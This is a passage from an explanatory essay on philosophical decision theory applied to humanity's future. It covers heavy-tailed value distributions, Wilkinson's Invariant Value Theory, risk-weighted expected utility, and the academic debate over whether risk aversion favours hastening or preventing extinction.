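to the sum. This has no upper limit as M increases, and the negative side has no lower limit, so the integral that should give the mean doesn't exist.

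Wilkinson thinks it implausible that good and bad futures are equally likely, for much the same reason as in the argument from intentions. He therefore allows different weights, a₁ for positive values and a₂ for negative ones. If we ignore all futures further than M from zero, the mean is roughly

2(a₁ − a₂)√M

The table uses b = 1.

| Cut-off (M) | 60% chance that V is positive | 51% chance | 49% chance |
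|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | +16 | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| 10^12 | +165,000 | +16,500 | −16,500 |
| 10^24 | +1.65 × 10^11 | +1.65 × 10^10 | −1.65 × 10^10 |

The skew determines the sign of the mean, and the cut-off mostly determines its size. Evidence about how well future lives will go can help us choose a skew (the column), but the choice of cut-off (the row) depends on how large the future could be.

The sign of the mean is also less certain than the table suggests, because the calculation cuts off the good and bad sides at the same distance. At 51%, the mean turns negative if the bad side extends more than about 8% further than the good side. Giving suffering four times the weight of happiness, as some ethical theories would, doubles a₂ and makes even the 60% column negative.

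### Why a small credence is enough

Even a tiny probability that the cluster model is right leaves the whole distribution without a mean. Suppose someone gives the model a probability of one in a trillion, and everything else they believe implies a mean of +10. The model's good side still contributes a trillionth of infinity, which is infinite, and its bad side contributes negative infinity. A cut-off gives the distribution a mean, but that mean depends on where the cut-off is. With a 51% chance of a good future, the model adds less than 0.02 to the +10 if the cut-off is at 10^24, and about 165 if it is at 10^32.

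We could then never compare two options if expected value were our only guide, which Wilkinson considers absurd. We couldn't say that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals are equally good choices when our evidence about their effects is exactly the same.

### Can we rule out the heavy tails?

The most natural reply is that resources are finite. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whom Wilkinson quotes in the 2022 working paper, said that anyone who offers a related game is a liar, because they are pretending to have "an indefinitely large bank". The expansion that isolates the clusters also limits how many galaxies anyone can reach, so the clusters should eventually run out of places to settle. Endless growth probably requires something more speculative, such as creating new "baby universes". Wilkinson says that physicists are far from settling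 whether this is possible, but that we don't know it to be impossible, and the argument requires only a small credence that it is possible.

However, the mean exists only if that credence shrinks quickly enough. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the true limit on the future's size is 100 times our best estimate, a 1% chance that it is 10,000 times as large, and so on. Each step multiplies √M by ten and divides the probability by ten, so every step adds the same amount and the sum is infinite. If the probability fell a hundredfold at each step instead, the mean would exist. The reply from finite resources therefore works only for people who are very confident that physics limits growth, and more confident still that the future can't exceed the larger limits. That confidence seems reasonable for ordinary settlement of space, but harder to justify for physics that nobody understands yet.

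Another worry about the model is that a single disaster might destroy every cluster at once. Wilkinson similarly answers that we should give some credence to the possibility that no such disaster can happen, in which case having many clusters would protect life from extinction.

Value itself might also be limited. If no future can be better than some upper limit or worse than some lower one, the distribution always has a mean. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) discusses limits of this kind as a way to avoid fanaticism, in which very unlikely possibilities dominate a decision. But such limits conflict with an assumption that Wilkinson's argument shares with the total view, that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in individual lives. If value stopped growing at around 10^15 happy lives, a million more would add almost nothing, however good they were for the people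 living them.

The choice of limits can also determine the sign of the mean. With the Aquila game's shape and a 60% chance of a good future, the mean is negative if the limit on badness is more than 2.25 times as far from zero as the limit on goodness. If only goodness has a limit, the mean is minus infinity.

Wilkinson considers a related approach that leaves value unlimited but scores each outcome on a scale that grows more slowly than its value, in both directions. His example is the square root, but with the Aquila game's tails, the positive and negative totals would each still grow without limit, as fast as the logarithm of the cut-off. A cube root would make both totals finite. He prefers to avoid this approach because there are strong arguments for being neutral towards moral risks, and because it seems wrong to choose an attitude to risk just to make a difficult calculation possible.

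The last reply is to ignore remote possibilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this strategy "discounting" and notes that it solves many hard problems. For example, it lets people who hold absolute moral rules act despite a tiny chance of breaking one. Wilkinson considers whether we may ignore whatever we know won't happen. That might exclude the Pasadena game, but he thinks it would be wildly overconfident to say we know that life won't survive into the distant future.

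We could instead ignore a fixed share of probability at each end of the distribution. If we leave out the most extreme one in a million on each side, the Aquila game with a 51% chance of a good future has a mean of about 13,700. If we leave out only one in a billion, the mean is about 13.7 million. Both means are positive, but their size depends on the threshold, and we have no basis for choosing one.

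### Wilkinson's extension of expected value

Wilkinson's solution, Invariant Value Theory, trims the distribution in this way but uses no fixed threshold. We remove probability ε from each end, average the rest, and take the limit of that average as ε shrinks to zero. Whenever an ordinary mean exists, the result equals it. Under this method, the symmetrical Aquila game is worth zero, and adding a bonus s to every outcome makes it worth s.

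The trimmed average of a skewed game grows without limit as we trim less, so under this theory we have to compare options in pairs. We match the worst outcomes of one option with the worst of the other, the median with the median and the best with the best. Then we trim both ends and see what the average difference approaches as we trim less. If it stays positive, the first option is better.

| Choice | Verdict |
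|---|---|
| Two breakfasts with the same expected effects on the future | Equally good |
| Saving a child when this doesn't affect the far future | Better than doing nothing |
| Making future lives slightly more likely to be good, given survival | Better than doing nothing |
| Reducing extinction risk when good and bad futures balance exactly | No better than doing nothing |
| Reducing extinction risk when the future is skewed towards good | Better than doing nothing |
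| Reducing extinction risk when the future is skewed towards bad | Worse than doing nothing |

Some earlier proposals cannot do all of this. Mark Colyvan's Relative Expectation Theory also matches outcomes in pairs, but without trimming, and it can't compare options that differ in the probability of extinction. Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing a game at the figure that its average payoff over many plays will very probably be close to. This gives the Pasadena game a value of 0.69, although Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, argues that such figures may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. The method gives no value for the Aquila game, because the average payoff never settles. But Wilkinson notes that later theories by Easwaran and Christopher Meacham can also compare the options in all of these cases. Easwaran's later theory ignores values beyond a cut-off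 set at the same distance from zero on each side, then moves the cut-off outwards.

So even if V has no mean, we still need to know whether the future is more likely to be good or bad. Suppose an action raises the probability of survival from 80% to 81%, with a 51% chance of a good future. Its advantage over doing nothing is about 0.00022/ε, which is 220 when ε is one in a million and 220 million when ε is one in a trillion. As ε shrinks, this advantage grows without limit and eventually exceeds any fixed benefit to people alive now. If the chance of a good future is 49% instead, the action does harm, which also grows without limit as ε shrinks.

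Wilkinson calls this result surprising and perhaps counterintuitive, but suspects that no faithful extension of expected value theory can avoid it. The 2022 working paper presented it as support for an even stronger form of longtermism. The version published in 2026 more cautiously says that the result would not affect real decisions if the true distribution has a mean, or if it is too badly behaved for even the new theory to evaluate.

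The method of trimming may also be arbitrary. If we removed twice as much probability from the top as from the bottom, survival would be better than extinction only if the chance of a good future were above about 59%, so a future with a 51% chance of being good would count as bad. Wilkinson replies that only equal trimming gives every symmetrical distribution the value at its centre. This is a good reason for anyone who already thinks that equal chances of equal good and bad should cancel out, but that is close to what is in dispute.

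Another drawback of the theory is that it breaks a principle called Independence. If option A is better than option B, then a mix of A and some third option should be better than a mix of B and that third option in the same proportions. Wilkinson answers that any theory that keeps this principle must give up some other very plausible condition.

### Is a positive mean enough?

Even if the mean exists and is positive, it may not settle what to do, because some theories of rational choice let people care about risk as well as the average. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second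 reserve has the higher average, but choosing the first seems rational.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, allows this. Ordinary expected value is the value of the worst outcome plus each possible improvement on it, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak first passes that probability through a function R, which represents a person's attitude to risk:

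worst value + sum of (each improvement × R(probability of doing at least that well))

R is increasing, with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1. If R(x) = x, the result is the ordinary mean. If R(x) = x², the person is risk-averse, because squaring a probability between zero and one makes it smaller, which reduces the weight of improvements.

Suppose that the future has a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. The mean is

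−100 + 0.6 × 200 = +20

but with R(x) = x² the score is

−100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28

A risk-neutral person should prefer this future to extinction, valued at zero, while a person with this attitude to risk should prefer extinction, even if they agree about every probability and value. For the second person to prefer the future, the chance of a good one would have to be above about 71%.

### Pettigrew's argument

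In a 2024 article in *The Monist*, Pettigrew applies the theory to a choice between two charities. One reduces the risk of human extinction, and the other works to bring about a peaceful end to humanity. A unit of value is one year of an extraordinarily happy human life. The best future has 10 billion people living such lives for a billion years, and the worst has the same number suffering equally intensely for the same time. The last column shows the weight that each future gets if R(x) = x^1.5.

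| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happier | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Pettigrew makes the happy future 100 times as likely as the miserable one, to reflect the optimism of many people who want to prevent extinction. But in the risk-weighted score, the miserable future gets nearly five times as much weight as the happy one, because the happy future's small probability is raised to the power of 1.5, which makes it much smaller. The mean is about +10^14, while the risk-weighted score is about −10^12.

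A donation to the first charity lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the probabilities of the other three futures in proportion. This increases the mean by about a billion happy years but lowers the risk-weighted score by about 9 million. A donation to the second charity has the opposite effects. Someone with this attitude to risk should therefore prefer to hasten extinction, even though the future is good on average.

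The attitude isn't extreme, since it makes a 50% chance of creating 100 happy lives worth the same as creating 35 for certain. With Pettigrew's figures, any exponent above about 1.41 gives the same verdict, and an exponent of 1.5 or more gives it whatever the initial probability of extinction.

The verdict depends more on the values. Pettigrew considers the possibility that art, science and philosophy add value to the happy future, with no counterpart in the miserable one. With an exponent of 1.5, the first charity would be the better choice if the happy future were worth roughly three times as much. With an exponent of 1.6, the happy future would have to be worth roughly nine times as much.

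Pettigrew also suggests that people who aren't risk-averse may have to reach the same conclusion. In one example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to go on, without being able to consult the others. A fall would badly injure them all. Five would take the risk and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that when a decision could harm other people, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are fairly risk-averse, and people in the future probably will be too, so a decision on their behalf should be cautious.

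Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on this argument. He expects many readers to treat it as a refutation of the ethical theory behind it, which judges acts by the total happiness they produce, but the fault could also lie in the theory of choice. He remains agnostic about what to conclude. The argument shows that someone who defends preventing extinction because the mean is positive also has to defend using the mean.

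### Should moral choices be risk-averse?

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) dispute each step of the argument, including the claim that we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. They think the climbers' case shows at most that we shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. That principle would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without asking how risk-averse the patient is in general.

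Adopting the attitudes of future people creates a further problem, because our choices affect who those people will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who could have a child now, with equal chances of a very happy and a very unhappy life, or a different child later, who would certainly have a satisfactory life. The earlier child would grow up cautious and the later one would love risk. If the parent adopts the attitude of whichever child is born, either choice will have been wrong, because the cautious child would favour the certain option and the risk-loving child would favour the gamble.

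They also doubt that hastening extinction is a good way to avoid a miserable future. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift probability from a miserable future to a good one than to extinction, so working against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming may be a better choice. Hardly any realistic route to extinction is peaceful, and war, runaway climate change and dangerous technology would also make a long miserable future more likely. These are strong objections to hastening extinction, but they don't restore the case for preventing extinction by methods that leave the quality of the future unchanged.

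Risk-weighted theory can also make it harmful to gain an option. In another of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, civilisations on two planets will both become utopias (+100 each) with a probability of 70%, or both become dystopias (−100 each). With R(x) = x², one such civilisation scores −2, so people with this attitude would rather end it. Suppose they can end their own now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting them end the other one too. Ending theirs now leaves the other planet's gamble, at −2. Waiting scores

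−100 + 0.85² × 100 + 0.35² × 100 = −15.5

Waiting makes their prospects worse, even though it could only give them an option they would want to use. So on this theory, the case for keeping humanity alive to let our descendants decide for themselves is weaker than it first seems.

Another objection is that risk-weighted choices can override what everyone affected wants. In Pettigrew's example, Ann is risk-neutral and Bob is mildly risk-averse. Under one policy, a coin toss gives Ann +12 or −8 and Bob gets nothing. Under the other, Bob faces the coin toss and Ann gets 1 for certain. Both prefer the first policy. But the second has a total one unit higher however the coin lands, so applying risk-weighting to the total requires choosing it. Pettigrew replies that a risk-neutral theory which adds up their welfare also requires choosing it, so the problem isn't specific to risk aversion.

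The most general argument against risk aversion appeals to the long run. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, compares a treatment that has a 50% chance of saving all 1,000 patients with another that is certain to save 400. Many of us would choose the second. But across 100 such outbreaks, always choosing the first treatment has a more than 97% chance of saving more people. Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always choosing the higher expected value, and that our individual choices should follow the policy we prefer.

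This seems right for decisions about medicine or ordinary charity, but it is hard to apply to the survival of civilisation, which we can't repeat a hundred times. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson shows that the long-run argument has exceptions, including decisions with very high stakes. If one outcome in a series of choices is vastly larger than all the others combined, the others can't average it out.

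Risk aversion also causes problems when the distribution has heavy tails. Suppose we apply the exponent of 1.5 to the Aquila game and cut off both sides at M. The good side's contribution then grows with the fourth root of M, while the bad side's grows with the square root, so making M 10,000 times larger multiplies the good side by 10 and the bad side by 100. However strongly the game favours good futures, the bad side eventually outweighs the good one, so even a tiny credence in the cluster model would make survival seem infinitely worse than extinction. To avoid this, a person would have to be risk-averse about very good futures and risk-seeking about very bad ones. Wilkinson describes a modified version of Buchak's theory that allows this by evaluating the two sides separately, but warns that supporters of the original may find it ad hoc.
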